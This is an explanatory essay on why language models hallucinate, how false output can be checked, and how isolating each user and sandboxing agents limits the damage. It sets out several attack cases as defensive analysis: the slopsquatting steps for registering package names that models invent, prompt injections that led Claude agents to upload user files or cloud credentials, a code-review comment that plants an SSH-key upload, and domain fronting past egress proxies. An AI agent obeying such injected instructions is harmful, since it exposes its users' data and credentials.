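This is probably too strong. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies that detected hallucinations from a model's own probabilities or internal activity. Anthropic also examined Claude Opus 5's internal activity with a tool that translates it into short descriptions. When the model invented facts, its internal activity often represented them as fabrications. The transcripts came mostly from an early version of the model and had already raised concern, so they don't show how common this is.

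Even so, a model's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. *CalibraRL* (2026) compared the two in a model that answers questions from documents. Accuracy tended to rise with confidence, but the average gap between them was about 32 percentage points, mostly because the model was overconfident. Many wrong answers had a confidence above 80%.

Developers can train models to follow a threshold t more closely. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that on BeyondAIME, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the trained models abstained more and hallucinated much less as t increased. At t = 1 the hallucination rate was zero, which a model can always achieve by declining to answer.

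This kind of training doesn't always work. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cites an earlier method whose developers found that their model did not learn to behave differently at different thresholds. Other methods teach the model to state its confidence as a number, but someone then has to decide which numbers are high enough to act on.

### What abstention costs

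Suppose Anna asks her assistant 100 questions. Its confidence is 95% on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30, and those figures match its accuracy. If it answers everything, she can expect 84.5 right answers and 15.5 wrong ones. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 75%, it declines the 30 harder questions, and she can expect 66.5 right answers and 3.5 wrong ones. On average, she avoids 12 wrong answers but loses 18 right ones.

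This trade may be worthwhile for payment terms, where a wrong answer could commit the company to something, but not for ideas for an office party. No single threshold suits both, which is another reason to let the user or developer set it.

Rewarding abstention loses more correct answers if the model misjudges its own knowledge. *CalibraRL* examined questions that a model sometimes answered and sometimes met with "I don't know". When the model did answer, it was usually wrong on many of these questions, so abstaining was sensible. But it was right more than half the time on some, and nearly always right on a few. Rewarding every abstention equally would encourage the model to withhold correct answers it could have given.

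### Error rates in 2026

A model can hallucinate less because it answers more questions correctly or because it declines more of them, and a single "hallucination rate" may not show which. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. It tests recall across 41 topics, without giving the model documents or web search.

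Anthropic tested Opus 5 on the benchmark's public questions before releasing the model in July 2026. The share of questions it got right minus the share it got wrong was 0.49. Since the two shares can't add up to more than 100%, it got at most 25.5% of the questions wrong and between 49% and 74.5% right. According to Anthropic, Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate was also 6% higher, and it abstained less often.

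Whether this is an improvement depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If both figures are percentage points, Opus 5 gave 11 more right answers and six more wrong ones per 100 questions than Opus 4.8. It would therefore score five points higher with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, but seven points lower with the three-point penalty for t = 0.75. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

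Headline hallucination rates can mislead if they aren't shares of all questions. The website Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had an accuracy of 57% on AA-Omniscience and a hallucination rate of 86%. These can't both be shares of all questions, but they would make sense if the 86% refers to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right. On that reading, it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on only about 6%, as we would expect from the scoring argument.

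Recall tests are weak evidence of how a model handles a contract it has been given. Anthropic measures this in a simulated audit of about 3,200 scenarios per model, which scores how often and how severely the model misrepresents files, tool results or the user's earlier messages. Because the score combines frequency with severity, it isn't a percentage of wrong answers. Opus 5 scored slightly worse than earlier models, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

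In a separate test, Opus 5 analysed data that contained a planted flaw or that existing code mishandled, and it identified the problem every time. A model can evidently do well on documents while its recall remains unreliable. *ACM Queue* gives hallucination rates from 2% for some models on short summaries to 50% on harder tasks in fields such as law and healthcare. Developers have long since replaced those models, but the figures show how much the rate depends on the task.

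### What retrieval and search change

In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's context. Web search does the same with pages from the internet. Both can supply facts that the model never learned or saw only once, such as a shopkeeper's birthday. Kalai and Vempala's analysis suggests that a database of facts would help even if it contained only facts from the training text, because the model would no longer have to remember everything.

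The theorems are also much weaker when the model is given a source. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that a model must contradict a document it has been given, because anyone who can check the answer against the document can discard the errors. They cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 improved more on this kind of error than on errors of recall. Xu and colleagues accept that their main theorem does not apply to a model with an outside source of knowledge, though they leave open how well such sources work at scale.

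The benefit of retrieval varies with the task and the quality of the search. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. Retrieval also doesn't help a model that miscounts or misreads. The model in *CalibraRL* was overconfident even though it had retrieved documents to work from.

Both mistakes in Anna's draft are of this second kind, since the assistant had already found the right contract. More searching would not have prevented them. Better training could make such errors rarer, and no theorem implies that these were unavoidable.

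## Why false output is hard to catch

A model will make some false statements however well developers train it, so people or software have to find them before anyone acts on them. In Anna's draft, the wording doesn't show that the 60 days is false or that the discount is invented.

Checks for false output range from database lookups, which settle narrow questions with certainty, to human review, which can cover everything but is slow and inconsistent.

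### Format and truth

Developers have long experience of validating forms. A date field can reject 31 February, and an order number can be compared with the list of real orders. An application can also make a language model fill in fields:

```json
{"recipient": "Marek", "payment_days": 60, "discount_percent": 2}
```

Software can confirm that Marek is among Anna's contacts, that the number of days is between 0 and 90, and that the discount is under 10%. The draft passes all these checks with both errors in it, because 60 is within the allowed range, as is the correct figure, 30. To tell which figure is correct, the software would need to have the right contract and interpret it. Free text is even harder to check because it has no list of fields. A phrase such as "as we agreed" contains a factual claim that a reader can easily miss.

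Checking can also take as long as doing the work. Suppose Anna needs three minutes to find the payment term and two to write the reply. If she looks up the term herself to check the draft, the assistant saves her only the two minutes of writing. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes the same dilemma for lawyers, who can either verify every statement by hand, which reduces the time saved, or risk not checking.

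Some work takes much less time to check than to do. A program that took a day to write may come with tests that run in a minute, which makes it a better candidate for automation than a letter about a contract.

### Checks with a definite answer

Ordinary software can recalculate a sum, run a program against its tests, or look up a case in a legal database. These checks are deterministic, so persuasive wording cannot change the result. But a program can run and still compute the wrong thing, and a case can exist without supporting the argument.

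A lookup can also give wrong results if its list is incomplete. Programmers build software from packages, ready-made pieces of code downloaded from public registries such as PyPI (for the language Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named were invented. The figure would have been 32.3% if the check had counted Python's built-in modules, which need no download, as invented. Retrieval cut the rate from 24.7% to 11.5%.

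In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) corrected a similar mistake in his earlier results. Some packages have one name in the registry and another in code. For example, programmers install the image library `opencv-python` but import it in their code as `cv2`. He had counted such names as invented even though the code was correct, and had used outdated package lists. His corrections lowered every model's measured rate by about a fifth.

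### When an attacker registers the invented name

The main study of invented packages is by Spracklen and colleagues (2025). According to *PackMonitor* (2026), they collected over a million recommendations from 16 models and found that 19.7% of the recommended packages did not exist. The models had invented 205,474 different names. In April 2026, Churilov gave the same programming questions to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions were invented, about the same rate as for the best commercial models in the earlier study.

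Models often invent the same name repeatedly, which makes an attack called slopsquatting possible:

1. An attacker asks models many programming questions and collects the names of packages that don't exist.
2. The attacker registers a malicious package under one of these names. Registration is free, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews a newcomer's first upload.
3. A programmer asks a model a similar question, and the model recommends that name.
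4. The programmer's software finds the name in the registry and installs the package, which runs the attacker's code.

An existence check would reject the name before step 2 and accept it afterwards. Running the program to test it would be worse, because that would run the malicious code. Churilov estimates that collecting names on the scale of his study costs about $1,160.

Such registrations seem to be rare so far. Of the 2,282 invented names in the study, 25 had been registered about six months later, at least one of them with malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers sometimes reserve names to protect programmers. However, the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

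Checking when a package was registered is a better test than only checking whether it exists. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts a package as hallucinated if someone first registered it after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. The model could not have learned about it in training. This test would flag a name that an attacker registered last month, but it would also flag a genuine new package the model found through a web search. It would miss a malicious package registered before the cutoff.

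### Invented cases in court filings

Checking that a source exists is a safer test for legal citations, because nobody gains by making an invented court case real. Many people still skip this check. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that relied on hallucinated material. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that the database held 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

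Vaquill counts 885 American entries involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by mid-October. Separate national lists are also growing. The British barrister Matthew Lee recorded his hundredth suspected or confirmed case in October, in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports 284 Canadian decisions.

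These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without anyone noticing a mistake. The rise could reflect heavier use of AI or more suspicious judges as well as more errors.

Penalties vary widely. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. Among lawyers' entries that recorded a payment of more than a dollar, the median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.38. In Canada, 42% of the cases ended in a warning and 35% had no recorded sanction. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford notes that false citations persist despite formal ethics opinions, training courses and court orders on the use of AI.

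An existence check would catch only about half of the known errors. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) gives a breakdown of 3,609 errors by the company LawDistrict:

| Error | Share | Check that would find it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 53% | Search a law database |
| The quotation is false | 20% | Search the text of the opinion |
| The case is real but the filing misdescribes it | 26% | Read the opinion |

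The true share of misdescribed cases is probably higher, since an opponent notices a missing case more easily than a subtle misreading. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports a court rule change requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Someone has to open the opinion to verify the second part.

### Legal tools that cite real cases

In 2024, the legal publisher LexisNexis advertised that its retrieval-based research tool gave "100% hallucination-free" citations. Magesh and colleagues tested that tool and two from Thomson Reuters on 202 questions, which they registered in advance so that they could not choose questions to suit the results. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no proper support.

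The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI reached it by failing to answer most questions properly. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates may be lower in everyday work. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database.

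Many of the errors concerned real cases. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had held, and presented a defendant's statement as the court's view. A link to a genuine opinion can therefore make an answer look more reliable than it is. The tool also sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it, which Magesh and colleagues consider dangerous because it hides the claims most likely to be false.

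These figures are a poor guide to current rates because they describe products from spring 2024, and Lexis+ AI's responses changed even during the study. But the problem had not disappeared by April 2026. According to Vaquill, a lawyer in the *Farris* case admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies.

### Comparing a claim with its source

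Software can try to check claims against their sources, as a careful lawyer does with an opinion. A typical checker splits a text into claims and finds the most relevant source passage for each. A language model then classifies the passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The contract contradicts the 60 days in Anna's draft and doesn't mention the discount, so a checker that found the right clause should flag both.

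Finding the right passage is often the difficult part. Magesh and colleagues traced 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations at least partly to a poor search. The most common cause for Westlaw's tool was faulty reasoning about the sources, which contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. A checker also has to search and reason, so it can make the same mistakes as the tool it checks.

Even a perfect comparison would show only that a claim agrees with its source. If Anna and Marek had changed the payment term by email last month, a checker that read only the contract would approve the old term and flag the correct one. In the legal study, Lexis+ AI presented a rule as valid and cited the case that had overturned it.

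It isn't always clear whether a source supports a claim, either. To test their grading, Magesh and colleagues had another expert independently grade 48 of the answers as correct, incomplete or hallucinated. The second expert's grades matched the original ones for 41 of the 48 answers (85.4%). Measured error rates for automatic checkers therefore depend partly on whose judgement is treated as correct.

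### Semantic entropy

When there is no source to check an answer against, software can ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to find what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked about the target of a certain cancer drug, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

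Comparing the wording of the answers would be misleading, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning:

1. The software asks the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness that its answers can vary.
2. Another language model compares the answers. If each of two answers implies the other, they go into the same group.
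3. The software estimates the probability p of each group. The simplest way is to count the share of answers in it.
4. It then calculates

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose Anna asks when Marek's company was founded, and five answers give 1998, three give 2001 and two give 2004. The result is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03

The result would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. An application can warn the user or decline to answer when the result exceeds a chosen limit.

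Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with six models on five sets of questions. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1. Semantic entropy scored 0.790 on average, while a measure that ignored meaning scored 0.691.

That is a clear improvement, but it still misses many errors. If the scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that flagged 10% of right answers would catch only about 44% of wrong ones.

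The method misses errors that a model makes consistently. If a model has learned a common misconception, or misreads the same clause every time, all ten answers agree and the semantic entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim the method guarantees correct answers. It can also raise false alarms. In one case, some answers gave the full date a television service launched and others gave only the year, and the software put them in separate groups although both were right.

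The researchers also withheld the passages that contained the answers, because models given those passages made too few mistakes to study. The results therefore don't show how well semantic entropy detects errors when a model has the source text in its context, as the model in Anna's office had the contract.

Longer texts take more work to check. For short biographies by GPT-4, the researchers had to break each text into separate claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and ask GPT-4 each question three more times. The method still detected false claims better than asking the model whether each one was likely to be true.

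### Models as judges

Developers can also ask a model, sometimes called a judge model, whether a text is true or well supported. There is some reason to expect this to work, because in the theorem by Kalai and colleagues, a model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a method that prompts a model with its own answer, along with alternatives it had produced, and uses the probability it gives to "true" as the confidence score. This method reached an AUROC of 0.698, well below semantic entropy. It seemed to improve with larger models, and all six models tested were small or old by current standards, so today's models may well do better.

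National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases the brief cited, 14 did not exist, which a database search would have revealed. After he filed more false citations, the court entered judgment against his client and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

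Checking a model's output with another company's model helps only if the two make different mistakes. Churilov tested five models from four providers and found 104 package names that all five invented. These made up less than 5% of the distinct invented names but about 42% of all mentions of invented names. The most frequently invented names are therefore often ones that a second model would also produce. He suggests that the models may have learned informal names from the same tutorials and web pages, or applied the same naming patterns too broadly.

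If a judge reads the documents it checks against, it is also open to prompt injection. Marek could use his hidden line to tell any assistant or checker that 60 days is correct.

### How many flags are right

A checker's usefulness depends on both how common errors are and how well it detects them. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, and a checker catches 80% of the false claims but wrongly flags 10% of the true ones.

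| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, or about 30%. The checker is still useful because a person can examine the 135 flagged claims instead of all 1,000, and only 1.2% of the unflagged claims are false, compared with 5% of the full set. But the checker misses ten false claims, and these seem more reliable because they have passed a check.

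A checker that performed at the level estimated above for semantic entropy would catch only about 22 of the 50 false claims and raise the same 95 false alarms.

As models improve, a larger share of the flags will be wrong. If only five of the 1,000 claims were false, the 80% checker would catch four of them and still raise about 100 false alarms. A reviewer would have to examine about 26 flags for each real error found.

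### What human reviewers miss

A knowledgeable person can check what a lookup can't, such as whether a case supports an argument or whether a later email changed a contract. ACM Queue calls expert review one of the most reliable ways to catch hallucinations in critical work. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. In one study it cites, people tended to trust AI answers even when the answers were wrong. In another, people followed a robot's instructions in an emergency even though they had just seen it perform badly.

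The second study involved robots, so it may not apply to someone reading a draft letter, but fatigue probably does. ACM Queue cites research in which even experts became complacent in tasks that required sustained attention. If Anna's last hundred drafts were correct, she has little reason to check the next one against the contract. A checker whose flags are usually wrong may have a similar effect on its reviewers. In the example with 135 flags, a reviewer who got used to dismissing them and dismissed a quarter of the correct ones would double the number of false claims that got through, from 10 to 20.

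Longer answers also take lawyers longer to review, because they contain more statements that could be wrong. In the tests by Magesh and colleagues, answers from Westlaw's tool averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

Courts have missed mistakes as well. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes how a federal judge in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order that a law clerk had prepared with an AI tool. The order cited a decision that did not exist, misquoted the legislation in dispute and attributed statements to fictitious people. The judge called the errors clerical, but in October 2026 an appeals court disagreed and gave the case to another judge.

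ACM Queue deliberately printed a fabricated reference after a sensible recommendation to label sensitive data and control who can see it. A note explains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented the reference and that no paper by the cited author supports the statement. Without that note, a reader would have had to look for the paper to discover that the reference was fabricated.

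## The case for isolating each user

Training, filters and human review all let some failures through, so supporters of per-user isolation try to limit how many people a single failure can harm. If each instance of an agent holds only one user's data and authority, it can't give away anyone else's, whatever it reads or gets wrong.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) divides the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage that failure could do, known as the blast radius. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the blast radius grows as agents become more capable and companies give them more access. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, draws a parallel with malware. About ten years ago, companies stopped trying to keep every malicious program from running. They assumed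 some would get in, and divided their networks so that an intruder could not get far.

Isolation also relies on older technology than injection filters do. When Anthropic prepared its chat service to run code, most of the security work was the traditional kind that keeps customers apart on shared infrastructure. The established isolation software has been dependable across Anthropic's products, but a network filter the company built in-house failed.

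### What isolation guarantees

Let R(u) stand for everything that user u's account can read, change or send. If the agents share nothing that could carry data or authority from one user to another, and the boundary around each agent holds, then

reach of u's agent ⊆ R(u)

With per-user isolation, a misled agent can reach only what its own user can reach. This limit does not depend on the model or on how an attacker words the injection. It also applies to hallucinations. If Anna's assistant invents a customer number that happens to be Ben's, the request fails because her assistant is not authorized to access his records.

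Both conditions are strict. Users can't share a memory, search index or password, though they can share the model if none of their text remains in the systems around it. Even with the guarantee, R(u) is as large as the user's own rights. Anna can email strangers, so her assistant can too. If she and Ben use a shared folder, her assistant can change what his assistant reads there.

### One credential for 500 customers

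Suppose a company sells an assistant to 500 small firms, including Anna's. In the cheapest design, one agent serves them all with a credential that opens the whole database, and the developer instructs it to look only at the current customer's records. The database cannot enforce that instruction. If the agent follows Marek's hidden line and requests every firm's salary list, the database returns them all because the credential is valid. With per-user isolation, Anna's assistant has a credential that covers only her firm's records, so the same request returns only her firm's list.

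The difference is large even if injections rarely work. Assume an attacker emails all 500 firms and each email has an independent 0.2% chance of success, the benchmark rate for Claude Opus 5. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.998^500 = 63%

With the shared agent, one success can expose all 500 firms, so an average of 316 firms would lose data. With isolated agents, each success exposes only one firm, so an average of one firm would lose data. But isolation does not make successes rarer, and if the email works on every assistant, all 500 firms lose their data under either design.

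The documentation for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, warns against sharing in this way. OpenClaw is designed for one trusted operator per gateway, the program through which people use the agent. Where users don't trust one another, the documentation recommends separate gateways and credentials, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines. Named roles within one gateway limit what colleagues can do, but the documentation does not count them as isolation between tenants. United Nations University's *Multi-User OpenClaw* similarly describes the single-user design as right for a personal assistant on one's own machine but a security failure when a whole organisation shares the assistant.

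### The layers and their costs

A service can build the boundary between users from several layers.

| Layer | What it enforces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process and system account | One user's programs cannot open another's private files | Careful setting of file permissions |
| Container | Each user's programs have their own view of files, processes and network | Start-up time |
| Virtual machine | Each user also has a separate operating-system kernel | More start-up time and less visibility for security staff |
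| Separate storage and memory | One user's documents and notes never enter another's context | More databases to run, and no pooled knowledge |
| Short-lived credential for one user | Other services refuse requests beyond that user's rights or after the credential expires | A system to issue, renew and cancel credentials |
| Egress control | Data can go only to approved addresses | Upkeep of the list, and blocked requests |

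Anthropic recommends considering virtual machines where a service needs stronger isolation, because containers share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds that a sandbox protects completely only if every relevant action passes through it. An agent that can call a helper program outside its container is only partly contained.

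Virtual machines used to be slow to start, but this is now a weaker objection to using them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a commercial service whose small virtual machines start in under 200 milliseconds, although it describes containers as the most common choice for running an agent's code.

Anthropic ran into other problems with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that uses a virtual machine on the customer's own computer. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Customers' security teams also complained that their software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets them retrieve event logs afterwards, but accepts that this does not replace live monitoring.

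Credentials need as much protection as the machine. Cowork leaves the user's passwords in the computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a token with reduced rights that is valid for one session. Anthropic can cancel that token without affecting the user's own access. An attacker who steals the token has less time and fewer rights than one who steals a permanent service key, although an automated attack may need only seconds.

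The agent may not need the real credential. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works with GitHub from Anthropic's cloud. The sandbox holds a limited credential that is valid only with a proxy, a program outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each request, for example to confirm that the agent is changing only its assigned code branch, and then attaches the real credential. McKerchar warns that a proxy without such checks could attach the real credential to a request that a misled agent has addressed to an attacker. He recommends tools with a fixed address for the most sensitive accounts.

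### How egress control works

Egress control also uses a proxy. In Claude Code, sandboxed commands can reach the internet only through a program outside the sandbox, which checks the requested site against a list of approved domains. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation, a request to a new domain normally prompts the user for permission.

The standard proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can read the name of the site but not what the agent sends. This makes it vulnerable to domain fronting, in which a program names an approved site in the visible part of a request and a different one in the encrypted part. Companies can install a proxy that decrypts everything, but McKerchar notes that this can be expensive and difficult.

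Even a request that really goes to an approved address can leak data. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on the approved list. Outside researchers placed a file with hidden instructions in a user's folder, along with an access key for an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic fixed the flaw by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token. It now advises developers to treat each approved domain as permission to use every function available there.

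A shorter list is safer but stops agents from doing more of their work. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for agents' code, points out that coding agents legitimately need to reach language models, package registries and documentation. Research agents need even more of the web, and someone has to update the list for each new service. McKerchar suggests that companies begin by recording traffic without blocking it, then add alerts for large uploads and newly registered domains.

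### A private key in a code review

UT Austin's teaching slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* follow one attack through several defences. Suppose a programmer named Ben asks his agent to review a stranger's code change and run its tests. In a comment in the change, the stranger tells AI reviewers that the test system first needs a "diagnostics bundle" and gives them a command that uploads Ben's private SSH key, a file that lets him log in to servers. Anyone with a copy may be able to log in as him.

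The slides cover the first four measures in this table. The last row applies the guarantee above.

| Measure | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| File checkpoint | None. It can restore changed files but can't recall a key that has left |
| Permission prompt | Shows Ben the command, which helps only if he reads it |
| File sandbox | Stops the agent from reading a key outside the project folder |
| Egress control | Stops the upload to an unapproved site |
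| Per-user machine | Keeps other users' keys out of reach, but not a key that Ben stores there |

The per-user machine does little to protect Ben, but it greatly limits the harm to other users. On a shared server with one broad system account, the same command could collect every programmer's keys. Keeping Ben's key off the machine, as the GitHub proxy does, protects him better because the agent then has no key to upload.

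Permission prompts are a weak defence because users who see many of them stop checking them carefully. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts, although most of those requests were probably harmless.

File and network limits also depend on each other. Without a network limit, a misled agent can send out any secret it can read. If it has no file limit, it may be able to gain network access by changing system files. Claude Code's file sandbox prevents changes outside the project folder, but by default it lets the agent read almost the whole computer. To protect the key, Ben would have to add a rule that denies access to its folder. If his list of approved sites includes all of GitHub, the agent might be able to post the key there.

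Anthropic tested a similar theft in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but also told it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The exercise used a single direct injection prompt, so the result is not a general success rate. But a defence based on the user's intentions has nothing suspicious to detect when the user supplies the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the theft.

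### Separating applications in IsolateGPT

One user's applications can also be a danger to each other. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, a paper for the NDSS 2025 security conference, built a system that separates them:

1. A central program called the hub receives the user's request and chooses the applications it needs.
2. Each application runs in its own process, called a spoke, with its own instance of the language model and its own memory.
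3. A spoke that needs another application sends a request through the hub in a fixed format. Ordinary code carries the messages, so an injection can't persuade it to skip a step.
4. The user approves the exchange, either each time or through a saved permission. The hub adds a warning if the request does not fit its own plan for the task.

In one test, a ride-booking application included an instruction for the model to add $10 to a competitor's fares. The attack worked in an ordinary system, where both applications shared a context, but not in IsolateGPT. In another test, a malicious email contained an instruction for the assistant to send out documents from the user's cloud drive, similar to the request for the salary list in Marek's email. This attack failed in IsolateGPT because the mail application could not access the drive without the user's consent.

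Wu and colleagues also ran 1,598 attacks from an extended benchmark, using GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% led to a permission request, which always came with a warning, and these attacks could go no further unless the user agreed. The two percentages measure different things, but even if the user had approved every request, far fewer attacks would have succeeded. The experiment did not test how real users respond to the warnings.

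IsolateGPT, which isolates applications from one another, completed the benchmark tasks about as well as a system without isolation. It added less than 30% to the response time for about three-quarters of the 103 test requests, although 42 of those requests used no application. Requests that used several applications took 65 seconds on average, up from 30, and the cost in a sample of requests was 1.85 times as high. Isolating users should slow an assistant down less than isolating applications does, because one user's assistant seldom needs anything from another's.

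The results support the broader idea that process isolation can work with language models, but Wu and colleagues did not test a boundary between users. They also excluded attacks that stay within one application, such as an email that makes the mail application misuse the mailbox.

### Five boundaries, none between users

In July 2026, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, surveyed research on agents according to where isolation first fails. They identify five boundaries:

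- between the user and the agent
- between the agent and its tools
- between the agent's decisions and their execution
- between one agent and another
- between the whole system and its environment, including web pages and emails.

Each boundary has a contract that limits how much trust, authority, capability and stored state may cross it. A crossing violates the contract only if it exceeds those limits. Marek's email may enter the context as information about an invoice. The violation begins when the agent treats the email's hidden line as an instruction, and it spreads when the agent opens the salary list and sends it.

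None of the five boundaries separates one user from another. Jing and colleagues recommend dividing shared memory, but mainly to protect cooperating agents from one another. They probably leave out users because keeping customers apart is an older cloud security problem, while their subject is how a failure moves through an agent's work. A service could separate its users perfectly and still allow violations of all five boundaries inside every account.

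### Sandboxes that users have to switch on

Products differ in how much isolation they provide by default. Some cloud-based coding agents run each task in its own sandbox with separate files, network restrictions and resource limits, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026). McKerchar recommends such remote environments over sandboxes on a user's own computer because they separate files and processes more strongly and need less configuration.

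He also reports that most agent products include some kind of sandbox but leave it off by default. Claude Code users have to turn on the local sandbox with a command. If it can't start, for instance because a component is missing, the program shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless an administrator has changed that setting. Anthropic says the sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's built-in file tools follow separate permission rules. OpenClaw has an optional setting that runs tool calls in a container for each session.

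Companies that build their own agents often have to add isolation themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared four vendors' platforms and found that only OpenAI offered its own ready-made sandbox for agents. The other three gave customers guidance on building one.

Even when a sandbox is on, customers may struggle to judge how far to trust it. Willison (2026) complains that vendors rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly enough for him to tell, though he praises Anthropic's account of its own.

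Sandboxes can save users trouble, so convenience does not fully explain why they are optional. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% because users no longer had to approve each harmless command.

### What restrictions cost in usefulness

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much work 12 coding agents could still do under security limits. Each agent attempted 89 tasks three times at each of three levels of restriction. At the first level, it had administrator rights, open internet access and freedom to change any file. The second level removed only the administrator rights. The third also restricted the network to a fixed list and made most files read-only. The operating system enforced these limits, and the agents had no warning of them.

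At the strictest level, every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and its costs rose by between 16% and 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest rise in cost, while Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success. Seven tasks became impossible because the rules forbade something the task required. Davidovich and colleagues note that the losses are slightly overstated because the automatic grading rejected some valid solutions.

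Removing administrator rights also reduces the number of tasks agents complete, so network and file limits do not account for all of the loss. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 71.9% of tasks with no limits, 56.6% without administrator rights and 53.9% at the strictest level. Grok 4.5 completed 82.0%, 73.0% and 74.9%, respectively. These results favour giving each user a separate virtual machine, where the agent can have administrator rights without gaining control of other users' machines. Claude Code's cloud version already gives the agent full access to its own isolated server.

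Cutting an agent off from its user's accounts would reduce its usefulness much more. text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks*, a post by a browser security specialist at Microsoft, says that a hijacked agent could do little damage in a virtual machine with no personal data or credentials, but that it also could not book a restaurant, order flowers and send the user's wife a calendar reminder. McKerchar has seen trial projects fail because companies restricted their agents too tightly.

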